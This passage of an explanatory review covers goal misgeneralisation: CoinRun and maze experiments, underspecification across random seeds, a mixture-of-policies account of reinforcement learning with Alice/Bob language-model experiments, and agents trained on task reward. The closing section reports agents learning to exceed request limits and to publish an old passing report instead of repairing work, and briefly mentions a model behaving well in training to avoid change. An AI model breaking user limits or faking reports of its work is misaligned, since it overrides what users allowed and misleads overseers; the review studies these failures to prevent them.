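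*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a toy assistant that books flights. The assistant searches for a scoring rule that predicts which flights Alice has chosen. Alice's own rule subtracts 1 for each unit of cost, 5 for a stop and 3 for flying at night. The assistant happens to find a rule that adds 1 for each unit of cost, subtracts 5 for a stop and adds 2 for flying at night. The table applies both rules to the two training choices and to a new choice between two invented flights.

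| Choice | Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training 1 | cost 7, non-stop, night | **−10** | **9** |
| | cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| | cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Training 2 | cost 8, non-stop, night | **−11** | **10** |
| | cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| | cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |
| New | cost 4, non-stop, day | **−4** | 4 |
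| | cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | **11** |

Both rules predict the training choices perfectly, because Alice's only non-stop option each time was a night flight. When given two non-stop flights, the assistant books the expensive night flight. Nobody gave the assistant wrong information about Alice, and more examples of the same kind would not have corrected the error.

### A coin that was always at the end

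The coin experiment by Langosco and colleagues produced the same ambiguity in a trained neural network. The game, CoinRun, gives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels with different enemies and obstacles, so it had to learn to handle unfamiliar layouts. But the agent always started at the left and the coin was always at the right, so moving right earned the same reward. The discount factor was 0.999, so a short horizon probably doesn't explain why the agent later tended to run past the coin.

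The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. Training on varied obstacles had made the agents skilful, but they learned to go for the coin only when its position varied too.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often such an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than that, which means the coin may have influenced them somewhat. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score.

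The amount of variety an agent needs in training differs between tasks. In Shah's version of CoinRun, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find it anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right-hand corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear in a region around that corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

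Another of their experiments shows a different kind of proxy. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward was consistent with either goal.

In the other, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. The proxy, collecting keys, was a useful step towards the reward in training, and the agent kept pursuing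 it when it was no longer useful.

### The actor and the critic

Langosco's training method used an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow and so helps to train the actor. The researchers tested what each had learned in CoinRun.

The researchers first gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. They then changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

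So the critic had learned to value being at the wall and the actor had learned to move right, neither of which the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues note that a mismatch like this between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralisation even if the critic had learned the correct values. The example also shows that inferring a policy's goal from its behaviour is uncertain, since "go to the wall" and "move right" look identical until somebody opens the wall.

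### How to tell a wrong goal from a lost skill

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of a policy's behaviour in the new environment. Perhaps it is acting as an "agent", which chooses a path τ that earns reward under some reward function R. Or perhaps it is a "device", a fixed rule d that turns observations into actions without aiming at anything. The probability of the path under each explanation is

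p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

where the sums run over all the candidate reward functions or rules, and η is how plausible each one was beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the policy's reward in the new environment is low and, on average, p_agent is larger than p_device.

In a test on simulated paths across a 20×20 grid, some paths went straight to where the goal had been in training, although it had since moved. The method gave these a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent. Others wandered at random until they met a memorised route, and these got a probability of about 0.07. The calculation is feasible on a small grid but quickly becomes impossible in a large environment, and it requires a sensible list of candidate goals. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition is precise about goal-directed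 behaviour but sets no threshold for how low the reward has to be.

Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. In the new setting, the system's behaviour must fit a goal other than the intended one. The system must also still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little retraining would make it do the task. The definition doesn't require the network to represent the other goal or to want anything.

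The distinction between blundering and pursuing the wrong goal affects which remedies work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. Improving the world model would probably reduce blunders in new situations, but if the reward estimate is wrong, the same improvement makes the policy better at pursuing the wrong goal.

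### Short training episodes and longer use

Shah and colleagues tested what happens when a policy runs longer than it did in training. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent on a 14×14 grid gets a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. Shields give no reward, but if a monster runs into an agent that has one, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters, and on apples once the monsters are gone.

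The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200. Each episode started with five monsters, and some almost always remained during the first 25 steps. An agent trained on 25-step episodes could therefore do well by always favouring shields. In the longer test, it often destroyed every monster and kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It still collected some apples, but fewer than the agent trained on 200-step episodes. The agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced grids without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

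Short episodes limit both how far ahead rewards count and which situations the agent meets. In this experiment, the missing situations seem to have caused the failure. Shields help only later, so leaving out rewards beyond 25 steps should make the agent value them less, yet it collected too many. Raising γ also would not have exposed the agent to a grid without monsters. Starting some of the short episodes without monsters would directly test this explanation. A developer who tested the agent only on 25-step episodes would not have found the problem.

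### When a slow learner becomes a skilled one

A policy can also bring about the distribution shift itself, by getting better at its task. In Tree Gridworld, another of Shah's environments, an agent earns 1 for each tree it chops down on a 10×10 grid. The grid has room for ten trees, and when n are standing, the chance that a new one appears on each step is

max( 0.000001, 0.3 × ln(1 + n) / ln 11 )

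The table shows how this chance changes as the forest shrinks.

| Trees left | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait, in steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 0.243 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.173 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

Thinning the forest slows its growth only gradually, but chopping the last tree almost stops it.

The agent learned while it acted, with no separate test and no resets. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so ten trees were usually standing. At this stage, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, and its experience fit both chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible. Once it became skilled, it cut down every tree in most of the 256 running copies of the environment, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time.

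The agent then learned to spare the last few trees. By the end, it chopped little when six or fewer trees were left and much more when there were seven or more, and six to nine trees were usually standing. In other runs, the researchers set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero. The agent still cut down all the trees, and the forest never recovered.

The agent initially cut down all the trees because it had no experience of scarcity, having until then been too clumsy to cause any. A myopic agent would also chop the last tree, since that earns 1 now and waiting earns nothing, but the same training method later taught this agent to leave trees standing, so its horizon must have been long enough. One could reasonably call this unfinished learning instead of goal misgeneralisation, since the agent eventually corrected itself. When the trees could not regrow, however, it had no opportunity to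 correct itself.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail, so these examples are weak evidence of how common the problem is. An exception is an agent that another team had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It often trained with a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always went to the wrong sphere, the agent skilfully followed it from one penalty to the next, even though its inputs included the rewards it had just received. It scored far worse than a random policy. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck in one place, but its score fell much less.

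*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses agents from over 100 training pipelines to study what makes an agent settle on one of several equally rewarded goals.

### Why a good average is not enough

The 2% result raises the question of how rare the informative cases can be before training fails. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) answers this formally. It treats the environment as a collection of levels, such as mazes with the cheese in different places, and compares the true goal with a proxy, such as going to the corner.

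- A level is **non-distinguishing** if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level never counts against pursuing the proxy perfectly.
- A level is **C-distinguishing** if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return for the true goal.

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the share in deployment. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

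Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and a policy pursuing the proxy loses 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others. If α = 0.01, its average loss in training is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. If β = 0.95, the same policy, with the same reward function, has an average loss of 0.95 in use because the mix of levels has changed.

Real training doesn't find the exact optimum, so suppose it stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. With ε = 0.02, the proxy policy in the example would meet this condition, since its average return is only 0.01 below the best. Theorem 1 in the paper generalises the example. Whenever α ≤ ε, there is a policy that comes within ε of the best average return in training, pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and falls more than βC short of the best return there. The proof uses the same arithmetic as the example. The theorem doesn't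 show that training will produce such a policy, only that one can meet the condition.

Better optimisation makes ε smaller, which should help as long as α is above zero. If α is zero, even perfect optimisation can't rule out the proxy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze environments, varying α from one level in 100,000 to one in ten. They trained the agent with domain randomisation, the standard method, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix. The last column of the table shows roughly what share of distinguishing levels the agent needed to learn the true goal.

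| Environment | True goal | Proxy | Share needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys as well | 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels. They also kept their skills on distinguishing levels, since they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

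Neither these shares nor the 2% in CoinRun is a general rule. The network received the dish's position six times in its input and the cheese's position only once, which made the dish easier to learn about. When the researchers gave each position once, ordinary training worked fairly well even with very few distinguishing levels.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing the mix of levels during training, so that a failure can't disappear into the average. They use regret, which for a policy π on a level θ is

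regret(π, θ) = best possible return on θ − return of π on θ

In minimax-regret training, an adversary looks for the levels on which the current policy has the most regret, and the policy trains on those levels to reduce it. In the example, the proxy policy has a regret of 1 on distinguishing levels and 0 on all others. The adversary would therefore choose only distinguishing levels, and the policy's average loss in training would rise from 0.01 to 1.

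An adversary that selected levels only for low returns would not work, because it could choose mazes in which walls surround the cheese. Every policy earns nothing in such a maze, so there is nothing to learn. Selecting for high regret avoids these mazes because the best possible return is also zero, which makes the regret zero. When the low-return adversary was tested in the cheese-in-the-corner maze, about 80% of its stored levels were unsolvable in most runs, and the trained agents performed badly even on ordinary levels.

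Minimax regret guarantees a limit on the loss in deployment. If the policy can observe everything about the level it is in, a single policy could be optimal on every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the deployment mix. With ε = 0.02, the loss in deployment would be at most 0.02 instead of 0.95, whatever the values of α and β. The guarantee is weaker if the policy can't observe the whole level.

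It also depends on three demanding conditions. The adversary must be able to choose the levels the policy will meet in use, it must find the ones with high regret, and the reward must be correct on them. For the heating controller, the training simulator would need a version in which the family moves to the study, and the reward would have to measure the temperature there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recognise that real reward functions may be wrong in these rare cases.

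In the experiments, the adversary stored high-regret levels and reused them. A more advanced method called ACCEL also added edited copies of those levels. Both methods require the best possible return on each level, which the researchers either calculated exactly or estimated from the highest return the agent had achieved on that level. A real developer would usually have only the estimate.

In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every regret-based method learned the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. With exact regret, ACCEL did well in all three environments at every share above zero, even one level in 100,000. The other combinations failed when distinguishing levels became too rare.

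In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. An agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the return possible on those levels, and therefore the regret. As a result, the adversary tended to choose other levels. This is a serious weakness because the estimate is least accurate on levels where the agent has never behaved well, which are the levels it most needs to train on.

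When the original mix had no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese. Someone therefore has to allow edits to the cheese's position, although they don't have to know in advance that the position will matter.

Regret-based training took nearly twice as long as ordinary training, for example 80 minutes per run instead of 40 in the two cheese environments. Running ordinary training for longer is not an adequate substitute. On the dish task, extending it from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion helped slightly, but with very few distinguishing levels it still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

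### Asking a mentor for help

More varied training can't cover a change that nobody thought of. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, it might keep booking tables when she wants video calls. Every training set has many conditions that never change, and designers can't vary them all. The agent could instead ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar.

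*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether asking for help could address this problem in CoinRun. The agent had trained with the coin always at the right-hand end, and its mentor was a second agent trained with the coin in random places. When the first agent's uncertainty about its next action passed a threshold, the mentor chose the action. The researchers measured the share of time steps on which the agent asked for help but didn't subtract it from the reward as a penalty, so the results don't show how much help is worth requesting.

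The agent always did better with a mentor's help than without it, even when it rarely asked. But when it asked based on its own uncertainty, it usually did so only after it had passed the coin and reached the far wall. Using a separate program to detect unusual observations worked somewhat better. Asking at random moments worked as well as that program and clearly better than relying on the agent's uncertainty, probably because random requests brought in the mentor earlier in the level.

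Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems on the test levels, which a real developer couldn't do, to find out how much better the timing of help requests could be. Both beat every other method, and even the mentor playing alone. The one that received the screen image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the first agent's internal representation of the screen. It asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4% of steps) than when it was present (6.1%), and mostly near ledges, where coins often happened to be.

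The agent's internal representation probably didn't include the coin at all, which fits Langosco's finding that the coin made no difference to the critic's estimates. Training never required the agent to detect the coin, so a coin in the wrong place would not have made the agent more uncertain.

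## What decides which of several equally rewarded behaviours is learned?

In CoinRun, moving right and going for the coin earned the same reward, but most agents learned to move right. Something other than the reward must have determined which behaviour they learned, and in some cases that factor is chance.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) investigated how much these choices matter. They studied models that learn from labelled examples rather than rewards, but the problem is the same. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test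 data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave very differently in other conditions, and the test would not reveal it.

The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Choosing the copy with the best score on ordinary photographs would not have helped, because that score had no clear relation to accuracy on the altered ones. A larger model that had first trained on far more images was more accurate on every test, but the standard deviation across its copies still rose from 0.1 points on ordinary photographs to 1.9 on images with altered contrast.

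The average is lower because pixelated images are hard for all the copies, and the spread is wider because training left something undecided. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this underspecification with a fault in the data, which would affect every copy. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous. A model trained on photographs of marked lesions scores better if it uses the marks, whatever its seed, and then has trouble with unmarked skin. With underspecification, a model that works in both settings can score just as well on the ordinary test, but nothing in the process ensures that developers get such a model.

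The differences can be much larger than a few points. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. But on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor, which it does not, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Some copies were using grammar, while others did little more than compare the words in the two sentences. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the two groups in separate valleys of the training loss, so a little more training of the same kind would probably not turn a word-comparing copy into one that uses grammar.

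A developer could train several copies of the model and choose between them with a test that separates the good rule from the bad one, but somebody would first have to think of the swapped sentences used in the test.

### What an agent learns from a red cross

Networks learn some features more readily than others, so chance is only part of the explanation. Brown and Young measured this using agents in small mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. In the simplest version, each training maze contained one goal object, such as a red cross. The agent earned 1 for reaching it and lost 0.1 on every other step, so "go to red things", "go to crosses" and "go to any object" all earned the same reward.

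The main analysis covered 108 agents. Twelve trained on a single goal, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then on a second. Further agents, some of which also trained with an unrewarded object in the maze, brought the total to 298. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects 100 times each, and some pairs included colours and shapes that no agent had trained to reach.

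The agents could have behaved erratically in these mazes, since the reward had never required them to choose between two possible goals. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If object A has score V_A and object B has score V_B, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores identified the preferred object about 90% of the time. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, although this doesn't mean that the networks contain a list of scores.

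Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour, and the cross had the strongest influence. An agent trained on a red cross mainly preferred crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mainly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence. Other researchers had already found that image networks of this type favour shape, so a different kind of network might rank the features differently.

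Earlier goals also affected later preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage.

The result was different if the two goals shared a feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent preferred red things even more strongly than before, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. A likely explanation is that an agent that already goes to red things can find the red cross without learning about crosses. The learning curves fit this explanation. Reward usually dropped when the goal changed, but in some cases it didn't, because the agent was already pursuing a feature of the new goal. Reversing the order of the goals could change the final preferences considerably, but only if the goals shared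 a feature.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to predict these preferences without training the agent. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten adjustable numbers, *w*, and simulates how training would change them. An object's value is

v = φ · Sw

where φ records which colour and shape the object has. The matrix S sets how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects the others. If the object is alone in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).

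Each stage of simulated training adjusts *w* to raise p + τh(p), where h(p) is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. The entropy term stops p from climbing all the way to 1, and τ sets its strength. Differentiating gives the direction and speed of the change in *w*:

(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

This is zero when v = 1/τ, so training raises the value of the current goal until it reaches 1/τ and then stops. If earlier training has already raised the value much of the way, there is less left to learn.

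A simplified example reproduces the main effects. Suppose that training on one feature does not affect the others, that every feature starts at 0, and that 1/τ is 12. Crosses gain value twice as fast as red, blue or diamonds.

| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 8 | 4 | 6 |
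| Red cross, then red diamond | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 4 | 8 | 6 |

After training on the red diamond, the red cross is already worth 6 because it is red. Crosses get 4 of the remaining 6, half of what they get when the red cross is the only goal. Diamonds keep their 6 because nothing in the second stage lowers it. With the blue diamond and red cross, reversing the order would change nothing because the goals have no feature in common. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that is later added to the light.

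The real model needs 57 fitted numbers, which all 298 agents share. Brown and Young scored its predictions by their KL divergence from the agents' actual choices, so lower is better. Random guessing scored 0.368, and the best possible score for any method that adds up the values of an object's features was 0.125. Latent policy gradients scored 0.151, which is 89% of the possible improvement over guessing. A version given only the most recent goal achieved 67%, and one given both goals but not their order achieved 88%, so including the earlier goal helped a lot, but including the order added very little on average.

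The method also worked on a kind of training it had not been fitted to. When the researchers fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it scored 0.185 on agents trained in two stages, compared with 0.378 for random guessing (lower is better).

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. This is an important limitation because, given the BERT results, a second run might have produced different preferences. They argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for it. They used mazes only eight squares wide, one type of network and one training algorithm. They also kept the discount factor at 0.95 throughout, so they did not test the effect of the training horizon.

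### How training selects among existing behaviours

A correct reward can be ambiguous for language models too. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) studies multiple-choice training in which choosing the correct answer and choosing a particular position earn the same reward. Although the training data contained no errors, the models' reasoning stopped matching the answers they selected.

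The maze agents started with random parameters, but a language model already has many behaviours before reinforcement learning begins. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens if training only changes how often the model uses each of them.

Suppose the model is a mixture of fixed policies and uses policy i with probability

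wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σ exp(ηⱼ)

The numbers ηᵢ, called logits, are all that training can change. If policy i earns an average reward of rᵢ on the training tasks, the whole mixture earns r̄ = Σ wⱼrⱼ. Raising ηᵢ slightly increases wᵢ at a rate of wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) and reduces every other weight wⱼ at a rate of wᵢwⱼ. Multiplying each change by the corresponding reward and adding them up gives

∂r̄/∂ηᵢ = wᵢrᵢ − wᵢ Σ wⱼrⱼ = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

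Gradient training therefore makes each logit grow at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). The logits of policies that earn more than the average reward grow, and the others shrink. Because of the factor wᵢ, if two policies earn the same above-average reward, the logit of the more common one grows faster.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy that earns less than the best eventually disappears. They also prove that if several policies are equally good, the one that was most common at the start keeps growing more common relative to the others.

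The second result is easier to see with vᵢ = exp(−ηᵢ), which is smaller for more common policies. vᵢ changes at the rate −(rᵢ − r̄)/Z, where Z = Σ exp(ηⱼ). This rate is the same for policies with the same reward, so the difference between their v values stays fixed. Suppose policy A starts at v = 1 and policy B at v = 2, which makes A twice as common as B. When A's v has fallen to 0.1, B's has fallen to 1.1, and A is 11 times as common as B.

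In the next example, A and B both earn a reward of 1, while C earns 0. The shares follow from the growth formula.

| Stage of training | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Early | 50% | 27% | 22% |
| Later | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Much later | 95% | 5% | 0.05% |

B's share rises at first, because B is better than C, but then falls as A's rises. Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether a policy like B disappears completely. In this idealised model it does. The growth rates of the logits add up to zero, so the sum of the logits stays constant. As C's logit falls without limit, A's has to rise without limit, while the fixed difference in v keeps B's from doing the same. But getting from the third row to the last takes about 70 times as long as getting from the first to the third, so a real training run could easily end with B still in use. Without C, A and B would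 both have earned exactly the average, and their shares would not have changed.

The algorithm also matters. Natural gradient ascent, a variant that adjusts for how sensitive the probabilities are to each logit, gives a standard equation of evolutionary theory. Under this variant, C still disappears, but the ratio of A to B stays at three to two.

*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) describes a similar process for writing styles, in which rewarding correct answers makes the more competent styles more common. A prompt that asks for an unusual persona can then bring out styles that training has not filtered for competence.

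### Alice and Bob

To test the theory, Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model with two known policies. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of school science questions. A policy called Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B. A second policy, Bob, does the opposite. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on equal numbers of Alice and Bob examples. It then began about half of its replies with "I am Alice" and half with "I am Bob", so the researchers could tell which policy it was using.

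They next applied reinforcement learning to A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to 0. The questions were identical except for the label, so the model still had the knowledge to answer B questions. Training on B questions had the reverse effect.

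Alice's share doubled but accuracy did not, because the researchers measured accuracy by always taking the model's most probable output, which exaggerates small imbalances between the policies. In preliminary tests with random sampling, accuracy on A questions doubled, from 0.30 to 0.60.

A policy that answered every question correctly would have earned as much reward as Alice in training. But fine-tuning had left that policy with almost no weight, so its weight barely grew.

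The same pattern appeared when the researchers changed the model or the task. The table gives accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

| Version | Tasks used in training | Other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38% → 79% | 39% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% → 65% | 35% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Wrong answers instead of refusals | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| Two kinds of question, no labels | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
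| English and Chinese reasoning instead of names | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

In the last version, one policy reasoned in English and answered only A questions correctly, while the other reasoned in Chinese and answered only B questions correctly. Reinforcement learning on B questions raised the share of Chinese reasoning on A questions from 40% to 95%, although the reward depended only on the final answer.

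### More training tasks and newer ones

Developers might hope to avoid this by training on a wider range of tasks. Barzdukas and colleagues therefore built a model with six labels, A to F, and 20 policies, one for each way of choosing three labels to answer and three to refuse. They trained it on A, D and F. Only one policy answers all three, so it earns more reward than the other 19. The model settled on that policy, with about 60% accuracy on A, D and F and 0% on B, C and E.

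Another possible remedy is to keep retraining the model on recent tasks. To test this, the researchers labelled the questions with years and created three policies. Each answered questions up to its cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused anything later. The fine-tuning examples were 80% from the 2024 policy, 15% from the 2025 policy and 5% from the 2026 policy.

After reinforcement learning on 2025 questions, the model used the 2025 policy 81% of the time. After further training on 2026 questions, it used the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Accuracy on 2027 questions, which neither round covered, was 0% throughout.

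In the first round, the 2025 and 2026 policies earn the same reward because both answer 2025 questions. The 2025 policy was more common in fine-tuning and became dominant, at 81%, as the theory predicts. But the evidence that training amplified its initial advantage over the 2026 policy is weak. If the 2024 policy had vanished and the other two had kept their original ratio of three to one, the 2025 policy would still have reached 75%.

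The failure on 2027 questions was largely built in, because none of the three policies answered them. The experiment shows that a model can be retrained successfully each year and still fail the next, and that this much reinforcement learning didn't create the missing behaviour. It can't show how often ordinary models contain policies that stop working after a certain date. The researchers were partly thinking of a model that behaves well during training so that developers won't change it. Their own model didn't need such a plan, because fine-tuning had taught it when to refuse.

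Ordinary language models may not divide neatly into fixed policies. Barzdukas and colleagues' account would fit 2025 work they cite by Yue and colleagues, which suggests that reinforcement learning may mainly make a model's existing reasoning more common. But Barzdukas and colleagues changed the labels, the names and the type of failure mostly one at a time, and found it hard to change all three together. A more natural test would start with an ordinary model, measure how often it shows each of several equally rewarded behaviours before reinforcement learning, and check whether it learns the most common one.

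## Do language-model agents trained on task reward respect limits in new settings?

Barzdukas and colleagues trained their models on single questions, but many language models now work as agents, which take a series of actions with software tools to finish a task. Users often limit how agents may work, for example by capping spending or requiring someone to approve a release. Developers commonly train agents on a task reward, which scores the finished work. If that score ignores the limits, the agent gets no reward for keeping to them and may score higher by breaking them.

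### Work that pays better without permission

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built training tasks that the agent can complete without breaking any stated limit, but in which some way of breaking a limit earns more reward than every permitted solution. To check this, Shen ran one permitted and one forbidden solution to each task through the agent's own tools, and kept the task only if the forbidden solution earned more than the best permitted reward, or more than a calculated upper bound on that reward.

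In the main example, the agent has a batch of computing jobs, which it can run locally or by sending requests to an outside service. Its instructions limit how many requests it may send, but the tools don't enforce the limit. The reward accurately measures the value of the completed jobs but ignores the request limit.

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO. In this method, the model attempts each task several times, and training strengthens the behaviour in attempts that scored above the group's average. Shen trained one version on the task reward alone and another with an added penalty for breaking any limit. The table compares both with the starting model. Each percentage comes from 48 attempts, two at each of 24 tasks.

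| | Starting model | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broke a limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Broke a limit and earned more than any permitted solution | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Completed the task within the limits | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Average work done with a small allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Average work done with a large allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

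All three models reached the minimum goal in every attempt with the small allowance, so none had to break a limit to do the job. A developer who tested only tasks with the large allowance would see that training on task reward alone improved the work, and would see no sign of trouble.

Shen calls a violation profitable if it earns more than any permitted solution could. On nine tasks, the starting model never broke the limit in 36 attempts, while a model trained on task reward made profitable violations in 32 of 36. Four attempts per task could easily miss a rare behaviour, so policy selection may still have strengthened something the starting model already did occasionally.

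Another set of tasks has a less accurate reward. The agent has to repair a faulty piece of work and publish a report showing that the work passes the checks. The reward is based on the report, so the agent can publish an old passing report instead of fixing anything. After training, the reported score was close to its maximum, but the measure of actual repairs had fallen from 0.926 to 0.208, even in the versions with looser rules.

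Both failures come from the reward, which stays high when the agent breaks the limits, so neither is goal misgeneralisation. A short training horizon doesn't explain them either. The reward came at the end and covered the whole episode, but the score never included the violation. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tests agents in small grid environments, similarly concludes that better exploration and credit assignment may not be enough to fix a proxy reward.

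### Why a minority of conflicts was enough

Real training data would presumably contain many tasks in which breaking a limit brings no benefit. Shen therefore mixed the conflict tasks with ordinary ones, in which the agent could do all the work within its allowance.

The mixture seemed to help only at first. After training on the same 64 cases, a model trained with 25% conflicts made profitable violations in 18.8% of attempts at the computing task, compared with 81.3% for a model trained only on conflicts. But when Shen continued training with the 25% mixture, the rate reached 97.9% (47 of 48 attempts) after 128 updates. On a similar task about allocating resources, it reached 83.3%.

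The longer run used 256 different tasks, so about 64 were conflicts, roughly as many as the other model had seen when it reached 81.3%. The ordinary tasks therefore seem to have delayed the violations without preventing them. This makes sense, because sending as many requests as possible was also the best policy in the ordinary tasks.

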